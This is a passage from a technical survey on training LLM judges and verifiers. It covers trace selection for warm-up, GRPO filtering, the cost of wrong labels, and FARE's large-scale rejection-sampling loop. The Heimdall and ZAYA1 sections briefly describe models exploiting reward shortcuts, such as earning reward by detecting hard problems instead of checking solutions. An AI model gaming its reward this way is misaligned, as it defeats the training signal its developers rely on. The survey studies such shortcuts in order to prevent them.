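In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not learned to reason at length. QwQ-32B wrote ten judgments for each pair of answers, and the researchers kept the longest one with the right verdict because they expected long traces to contain more self-correction and more alternative lines of thought. They trained the model for five passes on the resulting set of about 6,000 examples, then ran one pass of GRPO with a reward for the verdict only.

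QwQ outputs long reasoning followed by a short explanation of its verdict. As one baseline, Hong's team trained a judge on these explanations alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with average output length in tokens in brackets. The training pairs come from HelpSteer2, and HelpSteer3 is its harder successor.

| Training | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
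| None (instruct model) | 67.5 (354) | 65.3 (353) | 71.0 (382) | 63.8 (344) |
| SFT on explanations | 76.1 (383) | 72.0 (411) | 78.3 (453) | 67.5 (401) |
| SFT on longest traces | 74.9 (1,336) | 71.5 (1,588) | 85.4 (2,267) | 75.2 (3,229) |
| SFT on longest traces, then RL | 81.5 (1,019) | 73.3 (1,125) | 86.4 (1,423) | 75.1 (1,799) |

Before RL, the model warmed up on the long traces scored more than 7 points higher than the one warmed up on the explanations on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but slightly lower on the two HelpSteer sets. The largest gain was on RM-Bench's math questions, from 58.3 to 71.7 percent. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a majority vote over 16 short judgments used about 6,300 tokens per question and reached only 68.6 percent on RM-Bench.

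RL then shortened the judgments by 24 to 44 percent, even though the reward had no length penalty. The 4,096-token limit during RL may have contributed, since a judgment that hits the limit before its verdict gets no reward. Much of the length the judge had copied from QwQ was unnecessary for accuracy.

The explanations differ from the long traces in kind as well as length. A separate ablation tests length more directly by replacing the longest correct trace for each pair with the shortest. Training on the longest traces gave higher accuracy on every benchmark and longer outputs, but Hong and colleagues plot these results without printing the scores. Choosing within each pair is a good design because it keeps the rule from favoring harder pairs. But the ablation doesn't include a judge trained on randomly chosen correct traces, so the gap could mean that the shortest traces are unusually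 poor rather than that the longest are unusually good.

The benefit also mostly disappeared when the judges supplied rewards. After a correction for answer length, policies trained with the long-trace judge won 31.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and those trained with the explanation-only judge won 31.7 percent. The two judges had been about equally accurate on the kind of prompts used there.

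### Short, conclusive traces

SCI-Verifier (Zheng et al.) takes the opposite approach. It keeps only the final summary from examples written by a reasoning model, and discards responses from an ordinary instruct model if they are overly long or badly structured.

With complete traces, the verifier wrote much longer output but was no more accurate, according to scores the paper shows only as bars in a chart. Zheng's team explains that checking an answer against a reference is fairly simple and needs only brief reasoning.

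Other results on the benchmark support this explanation. The version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that reasons at length used 1,715 tokens per item and scored 77.0 percent, while the instruct version used 685 and scored 78.2 percent. The finished SCI-Verifier models averaged about 490 tokens.

The ablation may still be unfair to complete traces. SCI-Verifier's RL stage penalizes long outputs, so if RL followed the warm-up in this comparison, the verifier would have had to unlearn much of what it had learned from the complete traces.

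Khalifa and colleagues also limited the length of their examples, for a different reason. Their starting models could already reason at length but often repeated themselves or never reached a verdict. When the DeepSeek-tuned 14B model judged without further training, its accurate verifications were typically under 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones were most common at 7,000 to 8,000. Training on 1,000 filtered traces under a length cap largely fixed the repetition and missing verdicts for most of the models, and it raised the 1.5B model's score on the harder parts of ProcessBench by more than 70 points. A gain that large must come mainly from the model giving readable verdicts. Harder problems lead to both longer traces and more errors, so the shorter length of accurate traces does not show that brevity causes accuracy.

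### Ranking traces by the model's confidence

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, choose traces by how confidently the model wrote them. Their measure, $R^*$, multiplies two averages:

$$R^* = \left(\frac{1}{L_R}\sum_{i=1}^{L_R} p_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{L_a}\sum_{i=1}^{L_a} q_i\right)$$

The reasoning has $L_R$ tokens, which the model generated with probabilities $p_i$, and the verdict has $L_a$ tokens with probabilities $q_i$. Among the traces with the right verdict, the one with the highest $R^*$ becomes the training example.

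Take two invented traces that both reach the right verdict, which is a single token:

| Trace | Probabilities of reasoning tokens | Average | Verdict probability | $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Hesitant | 0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.735 |

The rule keeps the direct trace, even though the hesitant one ends in a slightly more confident verdict. The first average is meant to reward coherent reasoning, and the second to reward reasoning that leads firmly to the answer.

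However, $R^*$ measures confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong. Averaging also hides isolated problems. If one token in a 500-token trace has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.95, the average falls by only 0.002. The second factor may add little, because the probability of a verdict tends to be close to 1 once the reasoning is finished. The paper describes $R^*$ as a likelihood that favors minimal exploration, but averaging removes any direct penalty for length, so a long trace scores lower only if its tokens are less predictable.

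To test the measure, Chen, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on traces with correct verdicts, chosen either at random or by $R^*$. They call the models base models, but the scores before training suggest they were instruct versions. The table gives average scores on RewardBench.

| Model | Before training | Random traces | $R^*$ traces | Gain from $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.30 | 81.85 | 82.11 | 0.26 |
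| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.78 | 84.12 | 84.92 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.28 | 88.81 | 89.62 | 0.81 |

The paper's claim that $R^*$ "significantly outperformed" random selection overstates these results. Training on random correct traces raised the scores by 4.3 to 10.6 points, and $R^*$ added less than one. Each score appears to come from a single run, and differences of this size can arise by chance on RewardBench. If the rule had no effect, all three differences would still favor it one time in eight. Most encouragingly, the reasoning category improved for all three models, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. A small benefit is plausible, but a developer who chose examples at random would lose little on this test.

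The full ReasonGRM recipe also shows that the choice of traces mattered little. Its example judgments come from QwQ-32B itself after direct RL on preferences, with no stronger teacher. Direct RL raised QwQ's RewardBench score from 90.43 to 91.98. Fine-tuning the original QwQ on the selected traces gave 92.11, and a final round of RL on hard cases gave 92.30. The paper credits the fine-tuning with a "further" 1.68 points, but that is the gain over the original QwQ, and the gain over the model that generated the traces is 0.13. This fits Hou and colleagues' finding that SFT can reproduce most of the benefit of RL when an RL-trained model generates the examples.

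None of the three models in the $R^*$ test was trained with RL afterwards. $R^*$ favors predictable traces, and in Kang and colleagues' math experiments, the examples that were easiest to learn led to lower scores after RL. The rule might therefore help a judge that stops at SFT but hurt one that continues to RL.

### Repeating the judgment to test its reliability

*CE-RM* has the most elaborate filter of these projects and one of the smallest warm-up sets. Its 4B judge scores one answer at a time. It first writes criteria from the question alone, then scores the answer against them from 0 to 10. Hu and colleagues, the developers, had Qwen3-Max write three sets of criteria for each question. Under each set, it scored both the preferred and the rejected answer three times. The filter then has three steps:

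- It keeps a question only if every score for the preferred answer beats every score for the rejected one under the same criteria. With three sets of criteria, that makes 27 comparisons.
- It picks the set of criteria with the most consistent scores, and drops the question if even those vary too much.
- It keeps the evaluation with the middle score of the three, for just one of the two answers.

The second step minimizes the sum of two variances,

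$$i^* = \arg\min_i \left[\text{Var}(s_{i1}^c, s_{i2}^c, s_{i3}^c) + \text{Var}(s_{i1}^r, s_{i2}^r, s_{i3}^r)\right]$$

where $s_{ij}^c$ and $s_{ij}^r$ are the $j$th scores of the preferred and rejected answers under criteria set $i$. Suppose one set gives the preferred answer 8, 8 and 8.5 and the rejected one 5, 5 and 5.5. The sum is 0.11. Another set gives 7, 8 and 9 against 4, 5 and 6, for a sum of 1.33. The first set wins, and its middle score for the preferred answer is 8.

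This filter is much harder to pass by luck than a check for a single matching verdict. If Qwen3-Max scored at random and never gave ties, all three scores for the preferred answer would beat the other three one time in 20. That would happen under all three sets of criteria one time in 8,000. But the filter can't catch a consistent mistake. A judge that always scores the longer answer higher would pass all 27 comparisons whenever the longer answer was better. The filter also favors pairs that are easy for Qwen3-Max.

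About 2,200 examples remained from a pool of 12,000 pairs. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on them raised its average accuracy on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench from 72.8 to 76.5 percent, and RL on 5,700 pairs raised it to 81.1. When the judge rescored the same answer under the same criteria, the variance of its scores also fell, from 0.62 to 0.48 after the warm-up and to 0.18 after RL.

In an ablation, replacing the reliability filters with a basic check of the overall verdict lowered performance. The paper shows this only in a plot, and the simpler check was used for both the warm-up and RL data, so the result doesn't show how much careful filtering of the example judgments contributed.

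### Long or short?

The results of Think-RM and SCI-Verifier conflict less than they seem to, because "short" means different things in the two projects. Think-RM's shortest traces are still complete traces of QwQ's thinking, while SCI-Verifier's are summaries written afterward, which are closer to Think-RM's explanations. Their results still differ on the benefit of complete thinking, which beat explanations by more than 7 points on two of Think-RM's benchmarks but did not improve SCI-Verifier's accuracy.

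| | Think-RM | SCI-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the better of two answers | Compare an answer with a reference |
| Starting model | Instruct, 8B | Base, 4B and 8B |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | Several large models |
| RL after the warm-up | One pass, no length penalty | 20 passes, with a length penalty |
| Result for complete traces | More accurate on two of four benchmarks before RL | Longer output, no more accurate |

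The difference in task most likely explains this. A judge without a reference answer often has to solve the problem itself, while a verifier with one can skip that step. Think-RM's largest gain was in math, where solving the problem matters most. On the HelpSteer sets, complete thinking brought no gain before RL.

The starting model probably matters too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to learn to reason at length from the examples, while ThinkPRM's starting models already did so and needed to learn when to stop. But this can't explain SCI-Verifier's result, because its base models had not been trained to reason at length either.

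The effect of later RL is the least certain. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that short examples leave less room for improvement, but their models solved math problems rather than judging responses. Think-RM's RL stage removed much of the excess length, so starting with long examples may add little to the final output length if RL follows. If a developer stops after SFT, the outputs stay long.

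Studies of problem-solving models don't settle whether long or short examples are better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar selection experiment, with ten QwQ-32B solutions to each of 1,000 problems. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 57.9 percent in math after SFT on the shortest solutions, 56.3 on random ones and 56.0 on the longest. Unlike Think-RM, this experiment chose by length without first discarding wrong answers. Shorter solutions were more often correct, so the short set probably contained fewer errors. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that choosing long traces was hard to beat for general reasoning, but its best selection rules produced different length distributions, so length was not the only factor.

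A direct test would train the same starting model separately on each of four kinds of examples (summaries and the shortest, random and longest correct traces), with and without reference answers, and measure accuracy before and after the same RL. Think-RM's warm-up took about an hour on eight A100 chips and its RL about three, so all eight runs would take roughly 32 hours on the same hardware.

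## Filtering examples before and during reinforcement learning

The choice of traces matters only for the warm-up. For RL, developers filter the items themselves, removing those with wrong labels and those too easy or too hard to teach the judge anything. But filtering only by difficulty can increase the influence of wrong labels.

### The chance of a mixed group

GRPO learns only from mixed groups, in which some rollouts earn the reward and others don't. Suppose each of $G$ rollouts earns the reward with probability $p$, independently of the others. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the chance of a mixed group is

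$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of reward, $p$ | Mixed groups, $G=8$ | Mixed groups, $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 99.997% |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.999 or 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Eight rollouts on an item at $p = 0.99$ produce no training signal 92 percent of the time. Sixteen rollouts nearly double the chance of a mixed group but also double the computation. A large dataset full of such items slows RL because most of the computation is wasted. This may partly explain why Zheng and colleagues found that SCI-Verifier learned little from 180,000 mixed examples.

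When a model is trained to solve problems, very hard items waste rollouts in the same way, because nearly every attempt fails. This rarely happens with a judge that has only two possible verdicts, because even guessing produces groups with both right and wrong verdicts. The judge's wasted rollouts come mostly from easy items and from items on which it is confidently wrong.

### A dataset with some wrong labels

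Suppose a hypothetical dataset has 100 items, of which 70 are easy, 20 are useful, and 10 are mislabeled, and each item gets a group of eight rollouts. On the mislabeled items, the judge answers correctly 90 percent of the time, so it earns the reward in only 10 percent of rollouts.

| Items | Number | Chance of reward | Chance of a mixed group | Expected mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 0.99 | 7.7% | 5.4 |
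| Useful | 20 | 0.6 | 98.3% | 19.7 |
| Mislabeled | 10 | 0.1 | 57.0% | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | | | 30.8 |

About 31 groups are mixed, and about six of those are mislabeled and train the judge toward wrong verdicts. Dropping the uniform groups raises the mislabeled share of the batch from 10 to about 19 percent, but this doesn't by itself make the update worse, because the uniform groups had no effect on it. But if the developer then refills the batch to 100 mixed groups, about 19 of them will be mislabeled instead of six.

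In two-thirds of the mixed groups with a wrong label, exactly one of the eight verdicts receives the reward. That verdict is wrong, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65.

The problem grows as the judge improves. Suppose the chance of reward rises to 0.999 on the easy items and 0.95 on the useful ones, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on the mislabeled ones. Fewer than 11 groups are then mixed, and 32 percent of those have wrong labels.

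Difficulty filtering therefore can't replace label checking. A correctly labeled item that the judge gets wrong nine times out of ten has the same reward rate as a mislabeled item that it gets right nine times out of ten. The reward rate can still help a developer choose which labels to check, because even a guess earns the reward half the time. In this example, about 13 items earn three or fewer rewards out of eight, and rechecking them would find nearly all 10 wrong labels.

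That shortcut works only if the label errors are unrelated to the judge's errors. If a similar model wrote the labels, the judge may make the same mistakes and earn reward for them, which would make the mislabeled items look easy.

### Heimdall: filtering by the solver's success rate

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) at ByteDance tested filtering on a verifier. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, to train a reasoning model to check solutions to competition math problems, with no warm-up on judgments. The verifier reads a problem and a solution, reasons without a reference answer, and ends with 1 if it judges the final answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

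To create the training data, DeepSeek's 32B distilled Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a program labeled each solution by comparing its answer with the reference. Shi and Jin then dropped every problem whose 16 solutions were all right or all wrong. This filter depends on the solver's success rate, not the judge's as in the mixed-group formula. It also has a different purpose, which is to prevent a shortcut. If every solution to a problem is wrong, the verifier can earn full reward by detecting that the problem is hard, without finding an error in any solution.

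Shi and Jin tested the verifier on solutions to problems from AIME, a US high-school competition with 30 problems a year. With the filter, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.5 to 94.5 percent during training. A run without the filter fell further behind as training went on, but they show it only as a curve, with no final score. They also used AIME 2024 to choose the best checkpoint, which inflates the 94.5 percent figure. The effect is probably small, since with majority voting over many verdicts the verifier reached about 97.5 percent on AIME 2024 and 96.0 percent on AIME 2025, whose solutions seem harder to check.

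The curves suggest that the filter helped, but they don't show that it helped by removing the difficulty shortcut. The filter may also have removed many wrong labels. If a reference answer is wrong, a good solver's correct solutions all count as wrong, so the problem looks impossible and the filter drops it. A wrong reference is likely to survive only if it matches one of the solver's mistakes. A filter based on the judge's verdicts doesn't have this benefit, as the invented example shows. Rechecking the labels of the dropped problems would show how much of the gain came from removing wrong ones.

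The filter also leaves much of the shortcut in place. It keeps a problem with 15 right solutions out of 16, and a verifier that accepts every solution to that problem will be right 94 percent of the time. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each problem would lower that to 50 percent.

The solver's success rate also does not measure how hard a solution is to judge. On one problem that the solver got right 67 percent of the time, the verifier misjudged 17 of 64 solutions.

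### Dropping uniform groups during training

A filter that runs once, before RL, goes out of date as the judge improves. SCI-Verifier uses DAPO, a GRPO variant that repeats the filter at every step, a technique called dynamic sampling. DAPO generates a group of rollouts for each prompt in a batch, discards the groups in which all or none of the rollouts are correct, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. In the invented dataset, filling a batch of 100 would take about 325 items and 2,600 rollouts, compared with 800 rollouts without the filter.

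*DAPO* (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on math problems with 16 rollouts per prompt. The share of prompts whose rollouts were all correct kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer prompts contributed to each update, and the updates became noisier.

Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any single technique in the paper's table. It was the last of five techniques to be added, so its gain might have been larger or smaller in a different order, and 8 points is only 2.4 of the 30 problems. The extra sampling did not slow training much, because the longest rollouts already took up most of the generation time and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same score.

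Dynamic sampling would probably help a judge less early in training, when it is still guessing on many items and there is little to discard, than later, when it judges most items correctly. A group can also contain both correct and incorrect judgments either because the judge sometimes reasons well or because it guesses at random, and dynamic sampling doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Dynamic sampling can also neglect hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size discards most of them and concentrates training on a narrow band of medium difficulty. It instead samples more answers to harder prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p = 0.05$, eight rollouts include both correct and incorrect answers only 34 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes 59 rollouts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases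 the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts.

Both changes depend on correct labels. A mislabeled item looks like a hard one because the judge seldom earns the reward on it. With 32 rollouts instead of eight, the mislabeled items in the invented dataset would produce mixed groups 97 percent of the time, up from 57 percent. A larger advantage for rare rewards would then reinforce the wrong verdicts more strongly.

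### How much wrong labels cost

Experiments with problem-solving models seem to conflict on how much wrong labels matter. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, a model trained entirely on incorrect answers scored within 5 points of one trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, and their model still scored 72.0 percent on the same test, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. Results like these suggested that developers could use cheap, unreliable labels.

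Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined Shao's dataset and found that many of its "incorrect" answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize the same answer in another form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers against the list with a program and a second model, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4 percent of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

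They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned-up wrong answers and, separately, on correct ones. The model trained on wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller amounts of noise also lowered scores, by an average of 1.5 points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

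The wrong labels in this experiment were answers from the same model that Zhu and Kang trained, so it could easily produce them again. The model earned 149 percent more reward on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, so many wrong labels would look easy in a dataset that mixed the two.

Zhu and Kang also tested whether better algorithms could make up for bad labels. With half the training labels wrong, DAPO and four other methods scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on clean data, and none consistently beat GRPO trained on the same noisy data. This supports the lesson of the worked example, since DAPO and one of the other methods drop uniform groups.

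Real mistakes by human annotators had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and had to correct 372 of them (62 percent). Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected version. The original data was unusually bad, so annotation errors would do less harm in most datasets.

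#### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards and attributes much of the disagreement to the kind of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes lower its final accuracy.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theory of the random case. It defines

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

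where TPR is the share of correct outputs that earn the reward and FPR is the share of incorrect outputs that earn it. The model improves if $J$ is positive, stays where it is if $J$ is zero, and gets worse if $J$ is negative. If a random fraction $e$ of a judge's labels is wrong, $J = 1 - 2e$. This is the factor by which wrong labels reduced the advantage of sound reasoning in the earlier SCI-Verifier calculation.

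In theory, a positive $J$ affects only the speed of learning, but training runs are finite, so slower learning can lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that code-writing models scored between 14.6 and 16.0 at $J = 0.3$, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Tolerance for incorrect rewards also varies between models. Lv's Qwen model withstood reversed rewards on 40 percent of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30 percent.

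Part of Qwen's apparent tolerance may come from having memorized test problems. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct barely improved or got worse. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model completed 3.8 percent. Zhu and Kang used the same Qwen model, but some of their test problems appeared after its release.

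Which result applies to a judge depends on where the wrong labels come from. An annotator's random mistake reverses the reward for every verdict on that item, which resembles Lv's setup and may do limited harm. But many judges learn from labels written by other models, whose errors tend to be systematic, so the less optimistic results are probably the better guide.

#### Wrong labels that the model can reach

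Wrong labels also differ in whether the model ever produces the answer they reward. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces that answer and earns the reward, and inactive if it never does. With an inactive label, all the rollouts fail and the item only wastes computation.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems, varying the share of wrong labels. For inactive labels they used text that the model was unlikely to write, and for active labels they used wrong answers that it had just written. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six math benchmarks and three other benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 24.8% on the math benchmarks and 27.7% on the others.

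| Wrong labels | Math, inactive | Math, active | Other, inactive | Other, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels did more harm than inactive ones at every level, and at 90 percent they left the model worse than before training. The exact differences are less reliable. With inactive labels, the math score fell by almost 6 points between 10 and 30 percent and then hardly changed, which suggests that single runs vary by several points.

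A wrong label is inactive if the model never gives it as an answer. This almost never happens with a two-verdict judge, because the wrong label is always one of its two possible verdicts. A filter that keeps only groups with mixed rewards removes inactive labels but keeps active ones, so it protects judges from wrong labels less than it protects models that solve open-ended problems.

Yang and colleagues also tested a standard filter from classification, which keeps the examples with the smallest loss because models tend to fit clean labels first. With half the labels actively wrong, this filter cut the math average from 35.5 to 18.1, while keeping random examples gave 34.8. In RL, a small loss often means that every response in the group got the same reward, so the filter selected examples the model could not learn from.

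The paper's method corrects labels during training. It replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over time and its share of the rollouts is rising. At the same noise level, it raised the math average from 35.5 to 41.9. The method would be riskier for training a judge. If the judge is biased toward longer answers, its most common verdict on some items will be consistently wrong, and the method could replace correct labels with those verdicts.

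### Why training stalls

Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe similar problems in a full-scale project. ZAYA1-8B is a reasoning model from the US company Zyphra, which trained it with RL on math, puzzles and code. When progress stalled, the developers could usually trace the problem to one of three causes:

- The prompts were too easy.
- The prompts were effectively impossible within the number and length of rollouts allowed.
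- A flaw in the data or in the program that checked answers made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

They also found that small errors mattered more as the model approached the limit of what it could learn from the data. Even a crude checker gave a useful signal early in training, but later, checker errors, incomplete code tests and skewed answer distributions could outweigh the remaining signal. The same effect appeared in the invented dataset, where the mislabeled share of mixed groups rose from 19 to 32 percent as the judge improved.

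Zyphra filtered the data again between major stages, using the latest version of the model to remove prompts that had become too easy. The first RL stage included only prompts that an earlier model had solved at most 75 percent of the time. In another stage, a program raised the difficulty of a puzzle type when the model solved more than 70 percent of a group and lowered it when the model solved none.

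RL as a whole raised the model's AIME 2026 score from 68.3 to 89.1, but the developers didn't test the filters separately. Their account of the three causes is based on practical experience rather than a controlled experiment.

The 75 percent limit would be a poor choice for a judge that chooses between two verdicts. Guessing earns the reward half the time, so the limit would remove many items where the judge reasons fairly well and keep those where it guesses. In the invented dataset, it would remove all 70 easy items and leave 20 useful and 10 mislabeled ones, so a third of the remaining labels would be wrong.

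Zyphra's way of calculating advantages would make those labels even more harmful. In most stages, Zyphra divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, to give hard prompts more weight. If one verdict in a group of eight earns the reward, its advantage is 7, compared with 2.65 in GRPO. This helps when the rewarded verdict is correct, but it makes a wrong label more than twice as influential.

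### What filters throw away

Strict filtering can remove most of a dataset. In *BIG-MATH*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) started with about 643,000 math problems and kept roughly 204,000. Their filters removed duplicates, proofs, questions with several parts, and problems whose recorded answer looked doubtful. The team then added 47,000 multiple-choice questions they had rewritten as open-ended ones.

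For most of the data, Albalak and colleagues checked each problem's recorded answer against 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B and five to eight by the 405B version. They kept a problem only if at least one attempt matched the answer. They acknowledge that this probably removes hard problems with correct answers and can keep wrong answers that match a common mistake. If the smaller model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts and the larger one never does, the problem has a 47 percent chance of being kept.

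The filters also changed the mix of problems. Orca-Math, a synthetic collection of grade-school problems, made up 24 percent of the original problems before filtering and 41 percent after. The share from the main collection of olympiad problems fell from 23 to 16 percent, partly because that collection contained many proofs. A similar shift in a judge's training data would leave fewer examples of the difficult solutions that developers most need help evaluating.

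Multiple-choice questions were removed because a model can guess the answer without sound reasoning. The same rule would exclude all of a yes-or-no verifier's training data, since its answers can also be guessed. Developers of judges can't filter out guessing, but they can make it less likely to earn a reward. J1 required the right verdict in both orders of the responses, and Aletheia offered up to five candidates.

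Another drawback of filtering by difficulty before RL is that a few samples give only a rough estimate of $p$. With eight rollouts, a correctly labeled item at $p = 0.1$ fails every time with 43 percent probability, and a one-time filter would then remove it for good. DAPO drops the item only for the current step and can sample it again later. A developer who filters in advance could get much the same benefit by setting aside items that fail every rollout, checking their labels, and retesting them on a later version of the judge.

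## FARE and the case for large datasets

The judges described so far learned from at most about half a million judging examples, and several of their developers filtered their data heavily. By contrast, in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (October 2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues at Salesforce trained two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on 2.5 million examples. They did not use RL, which they considered too resource-intensive and brittle at that scale.

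### Where the examples came from

The examples cover five tasks: choosing the better of two answers, finding the wrong step in a solution, verifying an answer with a reference, verifying one without, and scoring an answer from 1 to 5. About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets with labels from people or leading language models. Xu and colleagues mostly chose datasets from 2024 or later and wrote a rubric for each one. They also adapted data made for other purposes, such as a source that pairs software issues with functions from the same codebase. The judge has to decide whether each function needs editing.

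The existing data was mostly chat comparisons, with few verification examples, so the team generated additional data. For questions with known answers, they sampled up to 20 responses per question from a pool of 12 language models and labeled each response by its final answer. For tasks where a model calls a software tool, a program inserted errors into correct calls, such as an extra argument.

### The training loop

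FARE's training repeats rejection sampling and SFT, each time on examples the judge has not seen:

1. Take a batch with the same mix of tasks as the full dataset. A batch has 50,000 examples for the 8B model and 250,000 for the 20B model.
2. Have the current judge write four judgments of each example.
3. Keep one judgment with the right verdict, chosen at random. If all four are wrong, discard the example.
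4. Delete the written critique from a fixed share of the judgments (40 percent at 8B, 60 percent at 20B), so that the judge also practices giving a verdict directly.
5. Sort the examples from easy to hard. Those the judge got right four times out of four come first, and those it got right once come last.
6. Fine-tune the current judge on them, then start the next round with the updated judge.

One pass over 2.5 million examples takes 50 rounds for the 8B model and 10 for the 20B model. GRPO would switch between sampling and updating far more often, typically every few hundred or thousand prompts. Once running, the loop also needs no teacher, which keeps the training text close to what the judge itself would write.

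To support this method, Xu's team cites *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which compared RL algorithms on math problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the starting model, plain rejection sampling with SFT (the RAFT method that Aletheia also tested) averaged 52.3 percent on three benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 56.3. A version of RAFT with GRPO-style limits on each update reached 56.1. It learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but its outputs quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

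FARE's loop resembles the plain version of RAFT, which scored 4 points below GRPO. FARE also samples less often than Xiong and colleagues, who drew new answers after every 1,024 prompts. The evidence for judges is even less favorable, as Aletheia's RAFT verifiers scored 12 to 13 points below those trained with GRPO.

Compared with random order, the easy-to-hard ordering raised an 8B judge's ProcessBench score from 53.4 to 58.0, but the judge's average on five pairwise benchmarks barely changed, from 61.5 to 61.1.

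### Why the 8B model started from a base model

FARE-20B started from gpt-oss-20B, a finished reasoning model that could already write usable judgments. For the smaller judge, Xu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base because they found the finished Qwen3-8B "over-trained". Members of the Qwen team had also said publicly that their finished models are hard to fine-tune further and recommended starting from the base models. Xu's team warmed up the base model on judgments by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, filtered by one round of rejection sampling.

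A base model probably needs some preparation like this before it enters the loop. If it is right 10 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, four attempts would produce a right verdict on only 34 percent of examples, and the loop would discard the rest.

The case against the finished Qwen3-8B is weaker, since the paper gives no results for a run that started from it. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) successfully fine-tuned the same model in *SWE-Lego*, using SFT to turn it into a coding agent and raising the share of software issues it resolved from 7.6 to 42.2 percent. Difficulty with further training may therefore depend on the task or the settings. Xu's team also suggests that a short phase of general alignment training before the judging data might have improved FARE-8B, but did not try it.

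### Gains over the starting models

The table gives scores in percent. When2Call tests whether a judge can tell when a model should call a tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline. PPE Correctness is the half of PPE in which only one answer is right. The gpt-oss-20B scores are for low reasoning effort, and the finished Qwen3-8B answered without its long reasoning mode.

| Benchmark | 8B after warm-up | Finished Qwen3-8B | FARE-8B | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
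|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 48.3 | 52.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.5 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| RM-Bench | 78.1 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call | 59.7 | 64.8 | 80.3 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| ProcessBench | 38.3 | 56.7 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 72.6 | 70.9 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 85.1 |

Both judges improved on every benchmark in the table. FARE-8B gained 7.4 points on JudgeBench, 25.2 on ProcessBench and 5.8 on VerifyBench-Hard. FARE-20B gained 4.9, 10.5 and 1.5 points on the same benchmarks. At low reasoning effort, the much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 83.5 on ProcessBench, slightly below FARE-20B.

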